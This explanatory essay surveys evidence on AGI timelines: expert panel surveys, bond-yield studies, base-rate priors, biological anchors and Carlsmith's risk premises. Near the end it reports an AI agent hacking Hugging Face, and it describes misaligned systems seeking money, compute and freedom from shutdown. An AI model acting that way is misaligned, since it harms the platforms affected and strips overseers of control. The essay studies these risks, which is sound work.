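The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel every month, and returning to the same people makes it easier to tell a change of opinion from a change in who replied. The institute says its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and will run for three years. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) describes an early survey answered by 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were researchers at policy think tanks.

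In its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then gave the year in which they expected that agreement, if it happened at all.

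The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. If agreement did happen, the expert's median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The median of 2050 assumes that agreement comes this century, so reporting these answers as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be misleading. Multiplying the probabilities by 0.8 gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall 50% date around 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

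In the same survey, panellists again answered a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact by 2040. The question uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("of the century") and agriculture at level 9 ("of the millennium"). The institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

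| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

Superforecasters started lower and moved about twice as far, which closed roughly half the gap between the groups. Across the matched sample, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The repeated question was about impact, so the answers do not show how far anyone's forecast date for AGI has moved.

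The Forecasting Research Institute has published two later surveys, but neither updates the AGI dates. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic decline. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, based on answers from June and July 2026, gives separate forecasts of health and economic growth for slow and rapid AI progress.

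Asking different people can change the answer by decades. The forecasters in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* had a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. That is 20 years earlier than LEAP's date, even though the standard is harder. These forecasters chose to answer a survey run by people known for expecting AI soon. Forecasters' accuracy so far does not show whom to believe, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people with early and late dates predicted 2025 about equally well.

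### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Panellists had instead forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030.

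titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, credits Yarrow Bouchard with catching the mistake and shows that it confused three questions. The first is how likely rapid progress is. The second is how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" as its most common answer. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

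The institute asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid", which is different from asking how likely rapid progress is. If a forecaster gives rapid progress about a 23% chance, and expects 85% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, the average expected share is 35%. The institute scores forecasts by squared error, so 35% is the best answer. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more probable of the two outcomes. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question.

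The institute corrected its white paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about the panel's future answers because it can score those forecasts in 2030, even if people still disagree then about how fast AI progressed. It also pointed out that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. titotal accepted both points but wanted the institute to ask for the probability directly and add a separate question that it could score. Although the correction fixed the report, nobody can now find out which question each panellist had in mind.

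Bouchard also objects that even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress. In that scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by 2030. People who expected less progress still had to choose it or a faster one, and seeing it labelled "slow" may have shifted their sense of what was normal.

The AGI question also depends on a future vote, but panellists estimate the probability of a majority, which is easier to interpret. The resulting dates could still be later than the panel's dates for AGI itself, because panellists may expect their colleagues to take years to agree that AGI has arrived.

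### What interest rates can reveal

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so bond prices might reveal beliefs that a questionnaire would miss. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in an essay and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, the return on lending after inflation:

r = ρ + σg

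Here g is expected economic growth, σ is how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time, and ρ is how much they discount the future, including the chance that they will be dead. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die, have little reason to save, so lenders would demand a higher rate. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%.

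At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or bonds were badly mispriced. In four countries with inflation-linked bonds, high real rates tended to precede faster growth, although the data covered few years and many of the periods overlapped. Chow and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on extinction risk, so they relied on studies of individuals, such as one showing that people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

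The 31% example assumes that investors are certain of explosive growth, so it overstates the effect of a modest probability of such growth. Suppose there is a probability p that, before a bond matures in T years, humanity either dies out or becomes so rich that the payment is worth almost nothing to the bondholder. All else equal, the bond's price falls by a fraction p and its annual yield rises by about −ln(1 − p) / T.

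| Chance of either extreme before the bond matures | Rise in 10-year yield | Rise in 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

The 10-year real rate was also 1.6% at the end of 2022. On this calculation, investors very probably did not see an even chance of either extreme by 2032. But a 10% chance over 30 years would add less than half a percentage point to the rate, an increase that would be hard to distinguish from the effects of an ageing population or government borrowing. The argument is much stronger against high confidence in very early dates than against a moderate probability of arrival by the 2050s.

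It also applies only to AI that transforms the economy. In LEAP's tenth survey, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% recently. With σ at 1, this faster growth would add three percentage points to the interest rate for lending in 2050, and less to the average rate over the preceding decades. An investor who shared this view could expect very capable AI and still accept a fairly low yield.

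Economists disagree about whether interest rates would rise. Uncertainty about the future can make people save more, which lowers rates. If only a few people gained from AI, everyone else would still have reason to save, although Chow and colleagues reply that rich investors have the most influence on bond prices. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" covers different things, so expecting more of it need not make people want to borrow.

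### Bond yields around model releases

The newest test, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026), examines how US bond yields changed around 30 AI model release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus moved their median date for AGI earlier. Yields did not rise around the other 13.

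The statistical evidence is moderate. Andrews and Farboodi compared the changes with those around randomly chosen dates, correcting for the number of bonds they tested. For a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, changes this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The figure was 8% in a test that makes weaker assumptions about release dates. With 30 days on each side, the figures from the two tests were 13% and 15%.

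The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. If each of 30 releases caused a separate and permanent fall of 0.1 percentage points, the total would be three percentage points. That would be a very large effect for AI news alone, so some of the measured fall may have reversed later or come from other news.

Yields fell when AI seemed to be progressing faster, which is puzzling. On the simplest model, investors had lowered their estimate of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the paper's title question with "No". The revised paper concludes nearly the opposite, that investors may take transformative AI seriously, since they react to news about it.

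In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig suggest that yields may be falling because of good news about growth. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending, which makes government debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would make US debt worth $1.3 trillion more and, if investors fully priced this in, lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. Yields could also fall if AI's gains go to wealthy households, who put much of the money into safe bonds.

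*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, whose weights anyone can download. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation based on government finances, since open models should raise productivity too. Until economists agree on what a fall in yields means, a fall is about equally probable whether transformative AI is near or far away, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should barely change a timeline.

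### When a survey change deserves its own update

People who update on surveys can double-count evidence, because respondents follow the same news as everyone else. For example, ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys. Someone who moved their dates earlier because of ChatGPT, and again because the 2023 survey showed that researchers had done the same, would have counted much of the same evidence twice.

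When updating on a change in a survey, forecasters should use the probability of that change given both the arrival window and the news they have already counted. In an invented example, a panel that has seen a year of impressive results would move its dates earlier 80% of the time if AI is close and 70% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.7, or 1.14, which raises a 20% chance of early arrival to 22%. Treating the survey as independent evidence with a ratio of 3 would raise that chance to 43%. The ratio should be near 1 whenever the news alone would have led the panel to move its dates.

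A forecaster should update separately on a change in survey results when comparable people have answered the same question and their reasons include something the forecaster has not already counted. Panellists may have seen unreleased models, or may understand better than the forecaster why a benchmark result matters. LEAP collects written reasons, so readers can check whether they contain anything new. Someone who has not followed AI news can treat the survey as a summary of it and update more, but should not then update again on the individual results.

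The 2023 change in the AI Impacts survey meets the first condition but probably not the second, at least for anyone who had followed that year's releases. LEAP's upward revision is better evidence because the same people answered twice, but it was small and came after months of rapid progress. It justifies at most a slight increase in the expected impact of AI by 2040.

A panel's forecasts can also lag behind published results. In LEAP's eighth survey, the median expert forecast that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. A few months earlier, Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* had reported that a model had already reached the score on a hard coding test that the median expert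 expected by the end of 2030. Forecasters who had read those results had good reason to predict faster progress than the panel did on those questions.

A survey's forecast can matter even when it has not changed since the last survey. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 may learn for the first time that the median expert gives it about 20% by 2039. Because many informed people disagree with them, they have reason to look for a mistake in their own thinking and perhaps to move towards the experts' estimate. If next year's survey gives the same dates, they have little reason to move again.

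## The case for starting from historical base rates

The experts and investors in the last section had all seen the latest AI news before they gave an opinion. A forecaster who starts from base rates first makes an estimate from how long comparable efforts have taken and how earlier predictions of AI turned out, and only then adjusts it for current results.

The best argument for starting from base rates is that people have often misread striking results. Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of AI for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. Some researchers in the 1950s and 1960s thought that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected a computer to be world champion within ten years. It took forty years, and the machine that beat the champion could do little besides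 play chess. A student who visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 found it in a state of "explosive growth". Within a few years the problems looked harder, because methods that worked in simple demonstrations failed on larger tasks.

In terms of Bayes' rule, these researchers thought such results were much more likely if human-level AI was near than if it was far off, but the two likelihoods were probably close. A forecaster who knows this history will choose likelihoods that are closer together for the next impressive demonstration.

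### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used this approach to calculate the probability of AGI by 2036. Davidson defines AGI as software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The calculation estimates what probability a hypothetical person should assign if they went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI as a field. Since then, this person has heard only how much effort went into AI research each year and that nobody had built AGI.

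The simplest method treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance for the next year and 20% for the 16 years to 2036. But it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within the first ten, although ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast.

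Davidson therefore replaces the initial 50% with a much lower first-trial probability, p. The true yearly chance is uncertain, so Davidson spreads belief about it over a Beta(1, 1/p − 1) distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose average is p. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (1/p + n)

and the chance of success within the next m years is

m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

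Davidson's preferred p is 1/300, which implies a 50% chance of success within the first 299 years. After 64 years without success, the yearly chance falls from 1/300 to 1/364. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 16 / (300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%.

A long run of failures barely lowers an estimate that was already low. If p, the initial yearly chance of success, is 1/1000, 64 years of failure lower the chance only to 1/1064, because someone who expected the work to take many centuries learns little from a few decades. Anyone who puts AGI by 2036 at 1% must have thought it extremely hard before research began. Davidson concludes that the failure so far cannot by itself justify a probability much below 5%.

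The forecaster Nuño Sempere defended Laplace's rule in the discussion of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (Davidson, 2021). He argued that high initial odds were not absurd, because the Dartmouth organisers had hoped for a significant advance in a single summer. He also suspected that past failures were being counted twice. People may call AGI "highly ambitious" because decades of work have not produced it, in which case a low p already reflects those failures and the formula counts them again. Davidson replied that AGI would have looked ambitious in 1956 too, since it would automate nearly all labour, but accepted that hindsight might have made the chosen range of p too low.

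### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a crude unit because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson's second version counts each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as a trial. It sets p so that the answer stays at 4.2% if the total grows by 4.3% a year, the average growth in the number of US researchers since 1930. Based on the number of published papers, AI research seems to have grown by about 11% a year. Each year of AI research then contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field, so the 64 past years count as 159 typical years and the next 16 count as 40. The formula gives 40 / (300 + 159 + 39), or 8%. The answer rises by less than a factor of 2.5 because faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances.

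The third version counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson starts from what one dollar would buy in 1956. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used nearly 18 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more. Davidson expected another three to six orders of magnitude by 2036, depending on whether the largest training run cost $100 million or $100 billion.

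This version requires converting research into an equivalent amount of computing power. On one image-recognition test, better algorithms cut the computing power required by a factor of 44 in seven years, while total research roughly doubled. Davidson therefore treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power, which gives 7% on the low spending assumption and 13% on the high one. The central figure rose to 15% when he added rough estimates of the computation in human brains and in evolution, some of which start the count much later than 1956.

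| What counts as a trial | Low p | Central p | High p | High p, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combines the three versions into one estimate, giving each a starting weight of 30% and assigning the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI cannot be built. Most of the weight is on counting from 1956, with 15% on counting from 2000. Bayes' rule then reduces the weight of the versions that gave AGI the highest probability of arriving before 2020. The result is a 7.5% chance of AGI by 2036, which Davidson rounds to 8%, and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs that Davidson finds plausible give between 1% and 18% by 2036. Nick Beckstead cited the 8% as one reason for the estimates that guided the Future Fund, a charitable funder.

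This reweighting can make a forecaster who was more pessimistic about AGI in 1956 more optimistic about 2036. Suppose a forecaster begins with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and gives the rest to Laplace's rule, under which AGI was very likely before 2020. The failure to build it by then raises the probability that AGI is impossible to more than 90% and leaves less than a 2% chance of AGI by 2036. If p is 1/100 instead of 1/2, the probability of impossibility rises only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%.

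### The record of AI predictions

Past predictions can supply a base rate too. If people have repeatedly expected AI within 20 years and been wrong, that is a reason to discount similar predictions now. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this with a database of 257 predictions about AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had compiled it by searching the literature since 1950. Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

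Predictions were often 50 years apart. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, with 34 of the 95 predictions, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which does not support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's, but this finding came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the mathematician I. J. Good appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong regrouped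 the predictions, 54% of those by AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers.

For its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person, and added a few missing predictions, which left 65. It found that people writing before and after 2000 expected similar waits for AI. But the six predictions from before 1980 all gave waits shorter than the 30-year median, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Public predictions also tended to be about a decade earlier than survey answers from similar people, probably because people with exciting views are keener to announce them.

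Even the cleaned sample is narrow, since Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Searching different social networks might have produced a different pattern.

Some famous examples of early optimism are also unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied saying it. But other early predictions were much too optimistic. In 1962 Good guessed that machines would surpass people by 1978, and in 1970 he moved the date to about 1994. A 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists found more cautious views.

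| Expected wait for human-level AI, 1972 | Share of respondents | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | by 1992 |
| 20–50 years | 32% | 1992–2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | after 2022 |

Nearly three in five gave dates that have now passed, but the largest group may still be right. Muehlhauser also concluded that the second AI boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems" for narrow commercial tasks. The MIRI search found only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. The history therefore contains one clear period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, which ended around 1973.

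A deeper problem with judging forecasters by their failures is that, before AGI arrives, only predictions that were too early can be shown to be wrong. As more predicted dates pass, the list of failures would grow even if forecasters were equally likely to predict AGI too early or too late.

Long-range forecasts on other subjects offer little help. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many forecasts were too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Few included probabilities, and without them nobody can tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time was well calibrated or badly overconfident.

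Shorter-term forecasts with clear milestones are easier to judge. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* presents its results as slight evidence that researchers could tell which areas would advance fastest. But text generation and coding had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

### The choice of reference class

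Davidson's formula needs a value for p, which has to come from some class of comparable cases. Davidson used four classes and called all the resulting arguments fairly weak. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for each value, counting calendar years from 1956.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies a serious research field set out to build, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 12% |
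| The same, conservative reading | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| The same, lower bound | 1/3000 | 0.5% |
| Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | at most 1/100 | at most 8.9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | at most 1/130 | at most 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson considers the first class the most relevant. It rests on 11 major advances that took a median of 75 years, but it leaves out the projects that failed, so the conservative reading is much lower. The second class is a check on the method. Research fields are trying to build many transformative technologies at once, and if each had a p much above 1/100, the same reasoning would predict more breakthroughs per decade than anyone expects.

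Mathematical conjectures have the best data and, in Davidson's view, the least relevance. They also show how a base rate can go out of date. Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, as an example of a problem whose solution date is very hard to predict, and took its age as a hint that it would probably not be solved soon. At a constant rate of 1/170 a year, it had about an 8% chance of being solved in the next 14 years. A proof found with AI arrived in November 2026. One event with an 8% chance is weak evidence against the rate, but the rate described human mathematicians working without AI, and there is little reason to expect it to hold now.

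The bound from transformative developments assumes that only two have occurred in all of history, which is too few to estimate a rate precisely. Growth statistics are also inconclusive, because the forecast depends on which period and economy the forecaster chooses. US income per head has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, which suggests that an explosion in growth is unlikely. But several models fitted to world output over a much longer period predict that growth will speed up considerably this century.

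Sceptics often prefer to compare the present with failed AI booms. If human-level AI was promised only during the boom that ended around 1973, Laplace's rule gives the present boom a one in three chance of producing it. Counting the 1980s boom as a second failure lowers that to one in four. Both figures are higher than any in the table, and they come almost entirely from the 50% chance that Laplace's rule assigns before counting any booms. One or two failed booms are too few to support much confidence that this one will fail.

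The start date of the count is a similar choice. With p at 1/100, counting from 2000 gives a 12% chance by 2036, while counting from 5000 BC, on the ground that people have always tried to automate their work, gives 0.2%. Davidson points out that technology advanced very slowly in ancient times, so those years should count for less. Weighting each year by its technological progress or economic growth reduces the thousands of ancient trials to one or two hundred and raises the chance to 4–5%.

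Choosing a reference class requires a view about what kind of problem AGI is, so base rates don't fully protect forecasters from their own theories about AI. A forecaster who relies on a single favourite class can get almost any answer between 0.5% and 12%. Averaging over several classes, as Davidson does, limits the error from a bad choice.

### When AI systems do much of the work

If 2026 ends without AGI, the calendar version of the formula will have 70 failures and ten years left before 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036 then falls from 4.2% to 10 / (300 + 70 + 9), or 2.6%. Yet since 2020, AI has gone from GPT-3 to agents that complete nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks. The estimate doesn't reflect this progress because Davidson's isolated observer learns only that there were six more failures.

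Davidson acknowledged in 2021 that, for some people, the excluded evidence about how close AGI is might be "the most important evidence we have". At that time the evidence mostly supported later dates, because existing systems were far from AGI. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 lowered the overall estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

Davidson also described two cases in which this kind of prior stops being useful. The first is a goal towards which people can measure their rate of progress. The second is an event with clear precursors, such as a large settlement on Mars, where it makes more sense to forecast when those precursors will first appear. Both descriptions now fit AI fairly well. METR's time horizons and the coding uplift figures measure progress, though people still disagree about what horizon an Automated Coder needs, and therefore about how much progress remains.

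How much the new evidence should change the prior depends on its likelihood ratio. If the starting probability of AGI by 2036 is 4.6%, and today's agents are three times as probable in a world where AGI arrives by then as in one where it comes later, the probability rises to 13%. It rises to 49% if they are 20 times as probable. Someone who thinks such agents could easily appear decades before AGI, as chess programs did, will choose a ratio nearer 3, while someone who sees them as the last stage before AGI will choose 20 or more.

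I think chess is a poor guide here.

The old lesson about narrow demonstrations only partly applies now, because a single model can write software, prove theorems and plan experiments, while a chess program could only play chess. A ratio well above 3 seems justified. Todd also found that superforecasters, who usually start from base rates, have underestimated recent AI results.

The starting point still matters even with a likelihood ratio of 20, which would raise a prior of 1% to 17% and a prior of 18% to 81%. Forecasters with these two priors would come close to agreeing only if the ratio were in the hundreds. Multiplying together the ratios from many benchmark results to get that high would usually mean counting the same general improvement several times.

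### What survives after 2026

Davidson offered 8% as a provisional estimate. He wrote that the more confidence readers have in arguments from the state of AI itself, the less they will "lean on this report's conclusions". Few people who have followed AI over the past two years have much reason to rely on that number now.

The argument for wide uncertainty has held up better. Armstrong and Sotala saw strong grounds for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty in any AI timeline prediction", and neither the spreadsheet error nor recent progress removes those grounds. Ord's forecast, for example, has an 80% interval that spans about a century. The gap between public predictions and surveys is another reason for caution, since many of today's best-known early dates come from people who chose to publish them.

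Base rates may still apply to whatever AI cannot yet do. Davidson considered the case where AGI requires several separate achievements and researchers have failed at each since 1956. Laplace's rule, applied to each, gives a 20% chance of completing them all by 2036 if one remains, 4% if two remain and 0.8% if three remain. Tadepalli similarly treats success in one area as weak evidence about the rest in doubting that automated AI researchers would quickly master other fields.

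These low figures depend on the achievements being independent, which Davidson called an aggressive assumption. The assumption looks weaker now because benchmark scores are correlated, though the models' shortcomings on Epoch AI's own work suggest that some skills lag behind. If these skills, such as judging which research findings matter, improve along with everything else, the multiplication is wrong and the low figures no longer hold. If they lag for years while coding and mathematics improve quickly, forecasters will have good reason to treat them as separate problems with slow base rates of their own.

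## What theoretical arguments about alignment can and cannot change

Theoretical estimates of how much computation a machine would need to match human intelligence help predict when one will arrive, so they change the arrival probabilities, p. Arguments about whether a highly capable AI would be misaligned mainly change r, the risk given arrival.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive from how much computation training it would take. Nobody could measure that amount directly, so she based six guesses on biology and called them anchors.

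| Anchor | Assumption | Operations needed with 2020 methods (median) | Years for better methods to halve the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes what a human brain computes while growing up, plus an allowance for inefficiency | 10²⁸ | 3.5 |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from feedback that arrives within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 3 |
| Genome | The network has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 |
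| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network waits hours or days for feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network waits weeks to years for feedback | 10³⁸ | 2 |
| Evolution | Training takes what all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 2 |

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Cotra also estimated how much computation developers could afford each year as chips became cheaper and budgets grew. Under each anchor, transformative AI becomes possible once developers can afford the required computation, which falls over time. Cotra weighted the anchors by plausibility and got a median of about 2050.

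In a simplified version, suppose developers could afford 10²⁴ operations in 2020 and ten times as many every three years. On the medium-horizon anchor, they start 10.5 orders of magnitude short of the requirement. Growth in affordable computation closes a third of an order of magnitude each year and better methods close another 0.15, so the gap closes in about 22 years, in 2042. On the short-horizon anchor it closes in 16 years, in 2036. A requirement 3,000 times as large delays arrival by only six years, so even a very uncertain requirement can give a usable date if the growth rates are right.

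Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejected the method in a 2021 essay on biology-inspired timelines, subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that a machine would not use computation in the way a brain or evolution does, so the amount they use is almost no help in estimating how much AI needs. A new AI technique could greatly reduce that requirement, and nobody can work out from biology by how much. He also pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had used an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines by about 2010.

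Cotra soon moved her estimate a long way, bringing her median forward to about 2040 in 2022. Kokotajlo put his own values into her spreadsheet and got about 2030. Yudkowsky thought a method that could give either 2030 or 2050 only restated its user's intuition more formally, though Kokotajlo recalls that working with the model changed his intuition. Beckstead summed up his view of the computation required as "I dunno", and spread his belief evenly over the orders of magnitude from the brain's computation to somewhat below evolution's.

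Yudkowsky was right that the biological anchors were too imprecise to distinguish between those dates. The AI Futures Project still uses Cotra's framework, comparing the computation a milestone needs with what developers will have, but it estimates the requirement from its three measured trends instead of from biology. Anyone who accepts those measurements has little reason to give much separate weight to estimates based on the brain or evolution.

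### Carlsmith's six premises

Arguments about alignment start from how developers train AI, which is by rewarding behaviour they can measure. A system may learn a goal that earns the reward in training but differs from what the developers wanted. Money, computing power and freedom from being switched off are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal may try to acquire them.

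In a 2021 report, Carlsmith split this argument into six premises about the period to 2070 and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands their effects | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look worth deploying | 40% | 21% |
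| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe, the loss of most of humanity's potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Only the first premise concerns dates. The probabilities of the other five multiply to 7.9%, which is r. If better evidence doubled the probability of the third premise to 80%, r would double to about 16% and the overall risk to about 10%, without changing anyone's estimate of when AI will arrive.

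Yudkowsky has warned that long chains of this kind tend to produce numbers that are too low, because people give each step a moderate probability and forget how much assuming the earlier steps are true should change their estimates of the later ones. The product is also sensitive to moderate changes in the premises. Raising the second to fifth premises to 90%, 60%, 80% and 60%, an increase of at most 20 percentage points each, gives an r of 25%. Carlsmith later put the overall risk above 10%.

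Others reach a far higher figure without such a chain. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), writing for MIRI, argue that AI will surpass human ability, that superintelligent AI will very probably pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected result of building it with current methods is human extinction. They are much less certain about timing, and would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would be only moderately surprised if it took two decades.

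The same separation appeared in a debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. They also disagreed about how well such AI would treat people and whether the fairly nice behaviour of current systems is relevant, and settling the question of timing would not resolve that disagreement.

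### When danger affects dates

Someone who doubles r after reading Carlsmith has learned nothing about chips or time horizons, so the usual advice is to keep the same timeline estimate. That is a good starting point, but alignment and timing affect each other in three ways.

Unreliable AI may slow the research that would produce better AI. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success. METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. If people have to check an AI's work, and checking takes a tenth of the time the work used to take, engineers can become at most ten times as fast, which is half the 20x uplift Kokotajlo associates with an Automated Coder. However, measured uplift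 already includes some of this delay, and developers have strong commercial reasons to fix faults that make their products less useful. They could also skip the checks, which would bring better AI sooner and make it more dangerous.

Fear of AI can also slow its development. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow its model development after one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some training after the summer's incidents, and that several researchers and company leaders now want a broader slowdown. A company's pause of a few weeks hardly changes a forecast measured in years, but a law might. If a funder sees a 30% chance of a law that would delay a milestone by three years, the expected delay is about 11 months. Lifland and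 colleagues' dates don't account for such a delay. A slowdown could also lower r if developers used the time for safety work.

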